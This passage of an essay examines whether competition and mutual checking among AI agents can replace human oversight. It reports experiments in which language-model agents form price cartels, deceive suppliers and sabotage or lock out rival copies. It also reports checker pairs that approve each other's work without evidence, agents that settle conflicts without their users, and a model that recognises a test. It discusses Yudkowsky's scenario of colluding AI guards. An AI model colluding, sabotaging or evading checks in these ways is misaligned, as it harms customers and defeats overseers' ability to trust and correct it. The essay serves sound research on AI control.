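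Competition made the models worse here, while Collina and colleagues' result suggests it should make them better. The two results are compatible because an audience can reward only what it perceives. Suppose an honest pitch offers a watch case worth 5 to the buyer, and a dishonest pitch offers one worth 3 but makes it look worth 6 with a false claim about the material. Alice, who knows the real values, compares 5 with 3 and buys the honest one. El and Zou's customers read only the pitches, so they would compare 5 with 6 and buy the dishonest one.

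The competing sellers also all gain from exaggeration, so their biases do not cancel out. Their training may even have made this problem worse, because the models learned from votes between two messages by the same model, with no competitor to point out false claims.

How much of a problem this is depends on what the buyer finds out later. A customer who wanted silicone will notice when the case arrives and may shop elsewhere next time. A doctor may need years to discover that a treatment was second best, and a voter may never learn that a campaign statement was false. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. AI safety is much like a credence good. A customer can tell whether an assistant is quick and pleasant, but she is unlikely to notice that it has a small chance of leaking her data or of doing something disastrous in a situation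 that has not yet come up. Competition will therefore make assistants quicker and more pleasant much more reliably than it makes them safer.

Markets for credence goods can still work if somebody tests the goods on the buyers' behalf. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive sales practices, and El and Zou based their test for false product claims on it. Companies can also refuse to take part. OpenAI's safeguards blocked El and Zou from training GPT-4o mini on election material through its service, though the researchers found no similar restriction for sales or social media. Testing, legal bans and company refusals are all forms of oversight, and the market benefits from them.

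### When markets no longer need people

Even well-informed customers have influence only while they have money to spend, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that they could lose it. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas, working mostly out of self-interest, want her money. She can usually pay because her own work is useful to somebody. The economy mostly consists of people producing things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour.

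Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people keep an economy in line with what they want. People can steer it deliberately, through boycotts, strikes and purchases that fit their values. They also shape it without trying, because companies need workers and customers. If AI systems did nearly all the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence would weaken. Strikes would achieve little, and as wages disappeared, people who live on them would have less to spend. The market would still respond to demand, but less and less of that demand would come from these people.

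Competition would speed this up, because companies that insist on strict human oversight would be slower than those that hand decisions to AI, and might lose business to them. The competition that was meant to replace oversight would then also remove the oversight that already exists.

In the milder version of this future, people live comfortably but have little say in what the economy produces. In the extreme version, AI companies and AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. The first welfare theorem does not rule out either outcome, since both could be Pareto efficient.

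*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written in reply, accepts that human wages may disappear but points out that somebody will still own the companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition from new AI systems could push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this view, the danger is that wealth and power end up with a few people, which is different from humanity as a whole losing control.

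This is a good answer to the claim that everyone would lose out, but it does little for people who own very little. It also assumes that AI systems invest faithfully for their owners and do not sabotage them. The argument for competition was that misaligned systems could still serve people well, so its defenders cannot assume that the systems are aligned. Taxes help only if the government wants to collect them for the public's benefit. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments funded by taxes on AI profits to have less reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer need.

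In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the opposition that such changes would provoke. He argues that people who saw their livelihoods disappearing would organise, vote and protest long before the process was complete, and that even the expectation of advanced AI could set off serious conflict. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to turn politics and public opinion against it. Societies have often pushed back against new technologies, which gives Jedlička's objection some support. However, the opposition he describes would come from people who see what the market is doing, judge it to be bad and force it to change.

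## Collusion and AI systems that check each other

Competition protects customers only if sellers compete, so Collina and colleagues had to assume that their providers do not collude. Parties collude when they should be competing with or checking each other but instead coordinate at a third party's expense. AI agents that approve each other's bad work collude against whoever relies on the checks, just as shops that agree to keep prices high collude against their customers.

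Collusion matters most for proposals in which AI systems guard against one another. A human reviewer may be too slow to catch an advanced AI system, but a second advanced system would be fast enough and might have a reason to try if their goals differed.

### Rivals as guards

The science fiction writer David Brin argued for having AI systems check each other in a 2023 essay for *Wired*, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He thinks societies have restrained powerful people mainly by setting them against each other, as when opposing lawyers expose each other's tricks. He would give each AI system a lasting, registered identity, so that others could refuse to deal with it if it misbehaved, and would reward systems that report others' misdeeds.

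*Gaming the Future* (2022), a Foresight Institute book by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, compares the idea to the checks and balances of the US Constitution. They hope that having many different AI systems deal with people and each other by voluntary agreement would prevent any single system from taking over.

Eric Drexler has a more detailed version, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He would divide any large project into four jobs:

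1. AI models compete to propose plans and to criticise each other's proposals.
2. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems in it.
3. Specialised agents compete to carry out small parts of the plan.
4. Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

No single system in this arrangement has to be trustworthy. But people still choose the plans and act on the reports, so Drexler's proposal reduces oversight and moves it elsewhere but doesn't remove it. Brin's comes closer to replacing oversight, although someone would still have to register the identities, decide which accusations are true and hand out the rewards.

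### Would the guards change sides?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless alignment improves enormously, rejected this approach in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argues that people could not take part in agreements among superintelligent systems because people cannot reason reliably about the systems' code (point 34). He expects that twenty such systems would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

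Point 35 is about using one AI system to check another. Suppose the first system has a secret goal of filling the universe with staples, and the second, which checks its designs, has a secret goal of filling it with paperclips. Their goals conflict, but each would do better with half the universe than if people stopped them both. If they can predict each other well enough to rely on a deal to split it, the second system will let a dangerous design through.

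The argument depends on the checkers deciding independently. Suppose ten checkers examine a harmful plan that succeeds only if all ten keep quiet. Success is worth 50 to each checker, while reporting the plan earns a reward of 1. A checker then does better by reporting if it thinks there is less than a 2% chance that the other nine will all keep quiet. If each of them independently keeps quiet 60% of the time, that chance is 0.6⁹, or about 1%, so the checker reports. If the checkers are copies that all decide alike, a checker that keeps quiet can expect the others to do the same, so it does better by keeping quiet.

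Drexler replies that designers can choose conditions under which collusion is a losing strategy, even for very capable and selfish systems. He contrasts two sets of conditions.

| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plot that works even if some refuse to join | A plot that one defector can ruin |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
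| Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repeated dealings in which each sees what the others do | Single decisions that others can hardly see |
| Common knowledge of the whole situation | Systems that know little beyond their own task |

He thinks the right-hand column is mostly good engineering anyway. For example, if a company applies a fixed model to each problem separately, the model has no memory of earlier problems and so cannot reciprocate.

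The disagreement is partly about different kinds of collusion. Drexler's conditions hinder the familiar kind, in which parties communicate, build trust and punish traitors. A deal based on predicting what another system's code will do would not require communication or a shared history, so limiting memory and messages might not prevent it. No experiment has shown AI systems making such a deal, but experiments on today's models cannot rule out that much more capable ones could.

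Drexler is also optimistic about how naturally his conditions will arise. A company that wants an agent to run its shop for a year will want it to remember last month, and agents that share a project work better if they can communicate with each other. Each condition makes agents less convenient to use, so someone has to worry enough about collusion to insist on it.

### When two checkers are no better than one

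AI systems that check each other can miss the same faults without colluding. If two systems each miss 10% of the faults in a program and their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so together they miss 1%. If they miss the same faults, the second system adds nothing and together they miss 10%.

Real checkers are likely to fall in between. The middle column of the table assumes that half of the faults each checker misses are missed by all of them, and that the checkers miss the other half independently.

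| Number of checkers | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if half the errors are common to all | Missed if all errors are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 10% |

If the checkers' errors are independent, each extra checker cuts the number of missed faults by a factor of ten. If half of the errors are shared, a second checker helps a good deal but a third hardly helps, because adding checkers doesn't catch the faults that all of them miss. Anyone who claims that mutual checking makes AI safe therefore has to show how independent the errors are. An operator can measure this by planting known faults and counting how many get past both checkers, though the result holds only for faults like the ones planted.

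Copies of one model behave very similarly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents running on the same model started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents in a writing workshop, free to choose any subject, repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 out of 2.4 million.

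These are examples of copies making similar choices, so they don't measure how many faults two copies would both miss. Anthropic also expects more variety in real use, where agents have different backgrounds and run on different companies' models. Still, if copies agree on something as arbitrary as a name, their mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

Even a checker that sees the problem may not change the outcome. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favored the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent each favored the right one. After the agents discussed the options and voted, groups running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was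 right nearly every time.

This counts against the idea that one honest critic is enough. The members of these groups weren't colluding, and together they had all the information they needed, but most of the groups still followed the apparent consensus. Giving every critic a veto would solve that problem, but it would also block good work. If each of five critics independently objects to 5% of good work, together they will block about 23% of it. People would then have to decide which objections to overrule.

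### High prices without an agreement

Price-fixing is the best-studied form of collusion among AI systems, and it can last without anyone enforcing it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If each firm sets its most profitable price given what the others charge, the price is 1.33 and each firm earns 0.08 per period. If the firms acted as a single monopoly, they would charge 2.05 and each earn 0.20.

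A firm that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that period instead of 0.20, a gain of 0.14. But if the others respond by going back to competitive prices, it earns 0.08 in every later period, 0.12 less than before the cut. Two periods of retaliation are enough to make the cut unprofitable, which is the textbook explanation for collusion among firms that compete repeatedly.

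Lee put a language model in charge of each firm, using the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. The prompt told each one to maximise its firm's long-run profit and did not mention coordination. The models could not communicate, but each saw all four prices for the last 20 periods, along with its own sales, profits and short notes. Lee ran every combination 20 times for 200 periods. The collusion index is 0 when the firms earn competitive profits and 1 when they earn as much as a monopoly:

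(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
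| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 of 20 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 of 20 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

The Claude and Gemini markets are in effect stable cartels, though no model made an agreement. The GPT market is not competitive, though its index makes it look that way. Its prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, which also hurt the firms.

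Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in markets with identical models, a difference that could easily be chance. The market mixing Gemini and Claude came closer to monopoly profits than the all-Gemini or all-Claude markets did, though prices were higher and customers worse off in the all-Gemini market. The clear exception was the market with one model of each kind, where half of the runs ended near the competitive price and customers got most of the benefit of full competition. So diversity can break up collusion, but customers would need to know which models were in the market to tell whether that had happened.

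Lee's evidence on retaliation complicates the textbook explanation. After the first 30 periods, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time, and Claude 18%. Prices seem to have stayed high largely because the models stopped adjusting them, with little threat of punishment. This let DeepSeek profit when it shared a market with Gemini, where it charged six cents less and took a good part of Gemini's earnings. DeepSeek had no reason to cut its price much further, so customers may still pay high prices even when a rival undercuts a cartel.

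These were small models at their lowest reasoning settings, tested in one market with one prompt, and Lee expects their ranking to change. Anthropic found similar behaviour in its own models. It put three to eight agents in a pricing game and had each try to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Anthropic does not report how many games it ran or how much the agents earned, so this shows that its models can collude but not how often.

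Some evidence also comes from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose after both firms in a two-firm local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

This is consistent with Drexler's view, since a few sellers who meet repeatedly and see each other's prices belong in the left-hand column of his table, where he expects collusion. But it also shows that blocking private messages is not enough to prevent collusion while the agents can watch what the others do. In most markets, sellers cannot hide their prices from each other without also hiding them from customers.

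### Agreements that collapse

Other experiments have produced cartels that formed and fell apart quickly. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which the score is the model's bank balance at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

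The July 2026 round included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that all three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. The others agreed, but Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight.

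Opus was no more reliable. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus also broke 11 truces, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi.

Two differences may explain why these agreements were so much weaker than the silent ones in Lee's market. First, bottled water is the same from any machine, so undercutting by a cent can win all the customers, while Lee's products differed, so a small cut won only some of them. Second, Lee told each model to maximise its own profit, but the Arena models had to earn more than their rivals, and a cartel that raises every member's profit equally doesn't help a model do that. This supports Drexler's advice to give AI systems opposed goals, although nobody has yet tested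 both kinds of goal in the same market.

The competing AI systems betrayed each other, but this did not make them honest with anyone else. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid its customers $8.54 in refunds over six games, while Sol paid $655.

The models could also report each other to "management", which always sent the same reply and never acted. Opus decided not to report Sol for breaking the price agreement. But according to Сизов, when Opus matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded a fine. The fine would have penalized a price cut that was good for customers. Brin's scheme, which rewards AI systems for reporting each other, would attract complaints like this, and somebody would have to tell them apart from honest ones.

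The forces that break up cartels won't automatically break up collusion among checkers. A seller that betrays a cartel gains customers directly, but a checker that exposes another checker gets nothing unless somebody verifies the report and rewards it.

The tendency to collude varies a lot between models. Tangermann's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a cartel that Claude Opus 4.6 formed. The later Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Then, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in its Arena games, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

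In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four games without colluding. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. Andon Labs found that all three models still deceived suppliers.

That is encouraging, but four games is a small sample, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays a report from Andon Labs that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the solo version as a test and recalled details from the paper about it. If a model recognises a simulation, its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

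Anthropic also examined how agents behave when their instructions conflict. It gave three copies of a model the same software to translate, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Copies of every model tested assumed the others were hostile and began to sabotage them, so copies do not automatically take each other's side. Copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 usually fought until one copy locked the others out, or never settled the conflict, while 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

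A truce is better than sabotage, and in many cases the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. In several runs, though, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers accepted the result and gave up on what their own users had asked for. This is a mild example of what Yudkowsky fears, because the agents settled the conflict among themselves without involving the people they worked for.

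### Pairs that approve each other's work

Collusion over prices matters to customers, but Drexler's proposal depends on critics and auditors. The closest test of these comes from Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, who used a game designed by Shi and colleagues:

1. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs and report what they found.
2. Each then accepts or rejects the other's report. The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has seen the complete record of the other's work.
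3. The messages between them are too short to carry that record, so the only verdict that follows the rules is to reject.
4. An agent earns 10 points when its verdict matches whether the other's work was in fact correct. Accepting usually pays.
5. The pair plays again, and both agents remember everything that has happened.

New agents followed the rule at first, and pairs that never received rewards never broke it together. Pairs that received rewards gradually began to accept each other's work without the required evidence. Cahyono counted this as established collusion once both agents had accepted in two rounds. He saved 15 such histories for each of three models, then resumed each history several times with one thing changed. The table gives the percentage of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

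| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rewards stopped, and the agents knew | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each such acceptance cost 10 points, without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| A new agent replaced one of the pair, rewards continued | 33% | 79% | 49% |
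| A new agent replaced one of the pair, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both agents lost their memory, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Unlike the agreements in the Arena, these were very stable. The collusion continued after the incentive that had caused it was removed, and penalties had little effect on two of the three models, even when the agents knew the reason.

In the sixth row, replacing one agent appears to stop the collusion only because the newcomer always followed the rule. The agent that stayed still accepted unsupported work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While rewards continued, the newcomer often began to do the same. Even when the newcomer was another company's model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. A shop that found two refund agents approving each other's mistakes could not count on solving the problem by replacing one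 of them with another company's model.

This evidence supports Drexler's view of memory. Erasing both agents' memories ended the collusion in every history. When Cahyono removed only the agents' past messages, only their private reflections, or only the reasons given with each verdict, some collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing part. Diversity reduced collusion much less than Drexler's table suggests.

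"Collusion" is a harsh word for some of this behavior. The agents could not satisfy a rule, so they found a workable substitute, as people in offices often do. When Cahyono made it possible to send complete records and planted faulty work, the agents went back to checking properly. Two of the models accepted none of 45 faulty pieces of work, and the third accepted two. This shows that the agents could still check work and were not protecting each other unconditionally.

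The result is still bad for anyone relying on the checks. Before the repair, the agents approved work out of habit, so an overseer who looked only at the verdicts could have mistaken a run of approvals for good work. The repair was also easy because Cahyono knew the cause, having built the game around it. In a real company, somebody would first have to notice that the checks had become a formality and then find out why.

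Training may offer a more general remedy. *PROVE* (2026) reports training an open model with 27 billion parameters in the same game, using fewer than 200 interactions. On new sequences of tasks, collusion fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their work. The trained agents kept their full memories and continued to receive feedback that favoured unsupported approvals, but that feedback no longer determined their verdicts.

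That makes a reduction claim fairly plausible. AI checkers could take over much of the observing and judging that people do now, if people keep testing them with planted faults and retrain them when they make mistakes. In *PROVE*, the game's human designers supplied the protocol that the agents learned to follow, and the agents had drifted away from it when left to themselves.

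## Groups that make and enforce their own rules

The agents in *PROVE* learned to follow a protocol that people had written. In some human communities, the members write their own rules, watch each other and punish those who break them. These communities are probably the best evidence that a group can regulate itself, and several researchers have looked for the same abilities in groups of AI agents.

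### The problem of the commons

A common-pool resource is a shared stock, such as a fishery or a pasture, that anyone in the group can draw on and that can run out. Suppose ten families each graze ten cows on a village meadow, and each cow gives 1,000 litres of milk over the summer. Every extra cow leaves less grass for the others and lowers each cow's yield by 10 litres. A family that adds an eleventh cow gets 11 × 990 = 10,890 litres instead of 10,000. But if every family does the same, each cow gives only 900 litres and each family gets 9,900, less than it started with. No family can fix this alone, because a family that removes its extra cow while the others keep theirs gets only 10 × 910 = 9,100.

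The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons". The usual remedies were to let the government control the resource or to divide it into private property. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2009, showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that some communities had instead managed their own pastures, forests and irrigation canals, in some cases for centuries.

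The village of Törbel in the Swiss Alps has its own written rules, which go back to 1483. Under a rule from 1517, no citizen could send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. The villagers counted the cows when they went up the mountain, and a local official fined anyone who had sent too many.

### Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom compared communities that had lasted with others that had failed, and identified eight features of the lasting ones:

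1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and members who take more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the number and seriousness of the offences.
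6. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments accept the members' right to make their own rules.
8. If the resource is large, small groups run their own parts of it within larger organisations.

She stopped short of calling these features necessary, since she had only a small number of cases.

Monitoring matters because many people will follow a rule only if they can see that others do. But it takes effort, and members who leave it to others benefit just as much, so a group can fail to monitor itself for the same reason that it overgrazes a meadow. The communities Ostrom studied solved this by making monitoring easy or profitable. In Törbel, the official kept half of every fine. On Spanish canals where farmers take water in turn, the next farmer is already waiting and will notice if the one before takes too long.

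The fifth principle is graduated sanctions. In Japanese villages that shared forests and meadows, detectives patrolled the land and could settle a minor offence by demanding some cash or saké. Serious or repeated offences could lead to ostracism or banishment. A small first penalty shows an offender that someone is watching, whereas a harsh one might drive away a member who made a mistake or had a bad year.

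Monitoring and penalties were not enough at Mawelle, a fishing village in Sri Lanka and one of the failed cases Ostrom studied. The fishers took turns casting large nets from the beach, and they enforced the turns. But they had no rule limiting how many people could fish, and without the authorities' backing they could not impose one. People brought in far more nets than the fishery needed, and earnings fell.

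### Oversight by members

Törbel's pasture had oversight even though no outsider ran it. The citizens performed all four of the supervisor's functions themselves: they set a limit on cows, counted them, compared the count with the limit and fined offenders. Some of Ostrom's other communities also relied on the state. Water users near Los Angeles, for instance, settled their pumping limits in court. Ostrom's successful cases are therefore evidence that oversight can move from a government to the members of a group, but not that a group can do without it.

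Applying Ostrom's principles to AI requires specifying who the members are. If they are people who share AI systems, as villagers share a pasture, her work is a guide to organising human oversight locally. If they are the AI agents, people are outsiders. Törbel's rules were good for its citizens but kept outsiders' cows off the meadow. Similarly, a society of agents could satisfy all eight principles and manage its affairs well at people's expense, so the last premise of the shared argument would still need a separate defence.

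AI agents also may not be able to make and enforce rules as the villagers did. Most people in Ostrom's communities had known each other for years, expected to stay and had a lot to lose if their neighbours turned against them. An agent that an operator can copy, restart or delete lacks all three conditions by default.

### Agents that write their own laws

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, language models shared a resource such as a fishery and could discuss how much to take. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that the resource collapsed in 43 of 45 combinations of model and scenario.

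Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave agents in the same fishery the power to make binding laws. A round works like this:

1. Each of five agents decides how many fish to catch. The fish left in the lake double in number before the next round, up to the lake's capacity.
2. The agents discuss the situation and may propose laws, which they write as short computer programs. A law can cap catches, impose fines, move money between members or expel someone.
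3. Software tries each law on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones for repair.
4. The agents see a summary of the law and a preview of its effects, then vote. If a majority approves, the software applies the law in every later round.

Each agent needs seven fish a round. It can make up a shortfall from its savings, but if they run out, it leaves the game for good. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, with five runs of up to 12 rounds for each model in each condition. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of runs that reached the end without any agent starving.

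| Fishery | Sustainable catch per round | Catch that five agents need | Survival without laws | Survival with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Barely sufficient | 35 on average, falling to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Insufficient | Falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under abundance, a benefit from self-government is plausible but far from established. Rehm matched each run that allowed laws with one that did not. In 12 pairs only the group with laws survived, and in three only the group without them did. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six comparisons, and making more comparisons increases the chance that at least one will look impressive by luck. Correcting for this raises p to .211.

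Laws hardly helped under scarcity. In the insufficient fishery, the agents could survive only by building up savings early, reducing their number or letting someone starve. Rehm's measure does not count expelled agents as starved, so a group that exiles a member before it starves counts as a success.

The agents often proposed expelling a member, but they almost always voted it down. Of the 2,171 laws they proposed in the main experiment, 16.9% had a preview that named a member to expel, and only 1.6% of those passed. Catch limits made up 46.6% of proposals, and 35.4% of those passed.

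Many of these laws were also badly designed. Even at its lowest capacity, a full lake could feed four agents, so expelling one member early could have been enough. Of the 118 expulsion laws proposed in the insufficient fishery, 91 would have removed at least two members at once, often including the agent that proposed the law. Members who would have had to leave voted for expulsion only 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time.

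Rehm then put several versions of one expulsion law from a game to a new vote. When the law took effect at once and the preview named the victim, 8.3% of votes were in favour. When the expulsion was delayed to a later round, so that the preview named no victim, approval rose to 54.7%. Two thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the delayed version, so they had not simply overlooked it. Telling them who would eventually be expelled lowered approval to 32.6%.

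Adding a single sentence could have an even larger effect. In the insufficient fishery, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no added sentence, 91% after a reminder of their duty to the community, and 2.5% after a suggestion to act in their own interest. Across all conditions, they reported ethical concerns on more than 90% of ballots, whichever way they voted.

Although the agents' reluctance to expel members is not a fault in itself, and many people would prefer agents that have it, delay and anonymity overcame it easily, which is worrying for safety. When AI agents make rules that affect people, the people harmed will often be unnamed and the harm will often come later, so the agents might approve rules they would reject if they saw a victim. Rehm did not test this with human victims.

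Three changes to the insufficient fishery show what might help. When the models could reason at length before they proposed laws and voted, survival rose from 2.5% to 27.5%, and every surviving group had expelled a member. When one agent could enact laws without a vote, survival reached only 15%, an increase that could be due to chance. When the experimenter gave the group a shared treasury of 100 units at the start, survival was again 27.5%, but ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

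The experiment also tests only part of Ostrom's account. The agents made the laws, but software recorded every catch and applied every penalty without error or cost. Ostrom's communities had to organise and pay for their monitoring and punishment.

### Who pays for punishment

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether agents will bear that cost themselves. They used a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot instead of taking from a shared stock. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds:

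1. Each agent gets 20 tokens and joins one of two groups. Only one of them allows rewards and punishments.
2. Each agent decides how many tokens to put into its group's pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the group's members.
3. In the group that allows sanctions, each member gets another 20 tokens to keep or spend. A token spent on a reward gives another member one token, and a token spent on punishment takes away three.

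If all seven agents are in one group, each token put in the pot earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 1.6/7 ≈ 0.23 tokens to the agent that contributed it. Each agent therefore does best by free-riding, or contributing nothing while the others contribute everything. In the group with sanctions, each agent ends a round with 52 tokens if all contribute fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in a 2006 study by Gürerk and colleagues. A free rider is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer.

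| Players | Average contribution | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last three are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. o1-mini wrote in its explanations that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it.

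The evidence for the second part is thin. All these models are old, and o1-preview played only one game. At medium reasoning, o3-mini did not free-ride at all, though it stuck rigidly to middling contributions. The models also differ in many ways besides reasoning. Rehm's comparison is cleaner because it turned reasoning on and off in the same models, and there reasoning helped the group. The two results may be compatible, since an agent that reasons carefully will find that free-riding earns it more in a public goods game, but also that everyone will soon starve when a shared lake is running out of fish.

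Unlike people, every model also rewarded more often than it punished. This is sensible in one respect, because a reward moves a token from one member to another, while each token spent on punishment leaves the group with four fewer. Rewards also sustained high contributions among Llama agents. But rewards work only if members want them, and the experiment did not test whether a group that rarely punishes could cope with one determined free rider.

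### Warnings on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a social network for AI agents. The agents post, comment and vote in thousands of communities, while the people who set them up mostly watch. Researchers can use it to study whether agents enforce norms outside games designed by experimenters.

An early study, *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026), found signs that AI agents enforce rules on one another. It searched 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments for instructions that other agents might carry out, and found such language in 18.4% of the posts. A higher share of the comments on these posts were warnings, such as calling something unsafe or against the rules, than on other posts. Insults were rare in both groups.

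Manik and Wang identified instructions and warnings by keywords. A post counted as an instruction if it contained a word such as "use", "run" or "should", so the category included plenty of harmless advice. They also had no data on whether any agent followed the instructions or changed its behavior after a warning.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 posts in a format for trading a Moltbook token, 96% of all posts that day. In communities that had nothing to do with trading, 305 of the 886 posts that discussed the flood of trading posts were complaints, some of them from communities it had not reached. The agents evidently recognised and objected to a breach of their communities' norms.

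It is unclear whether these warnings had any effect. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days and found no evidence that agents enforced community norms. It found that 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads, and until March the platform's routine instructions did not tell agents to check their posts for replies. Many authors may therefore never have seen the warnings that Manik and Wang counted. The agents could also have easily downvoted bad comments, but only 1,084 comments received a downvote.

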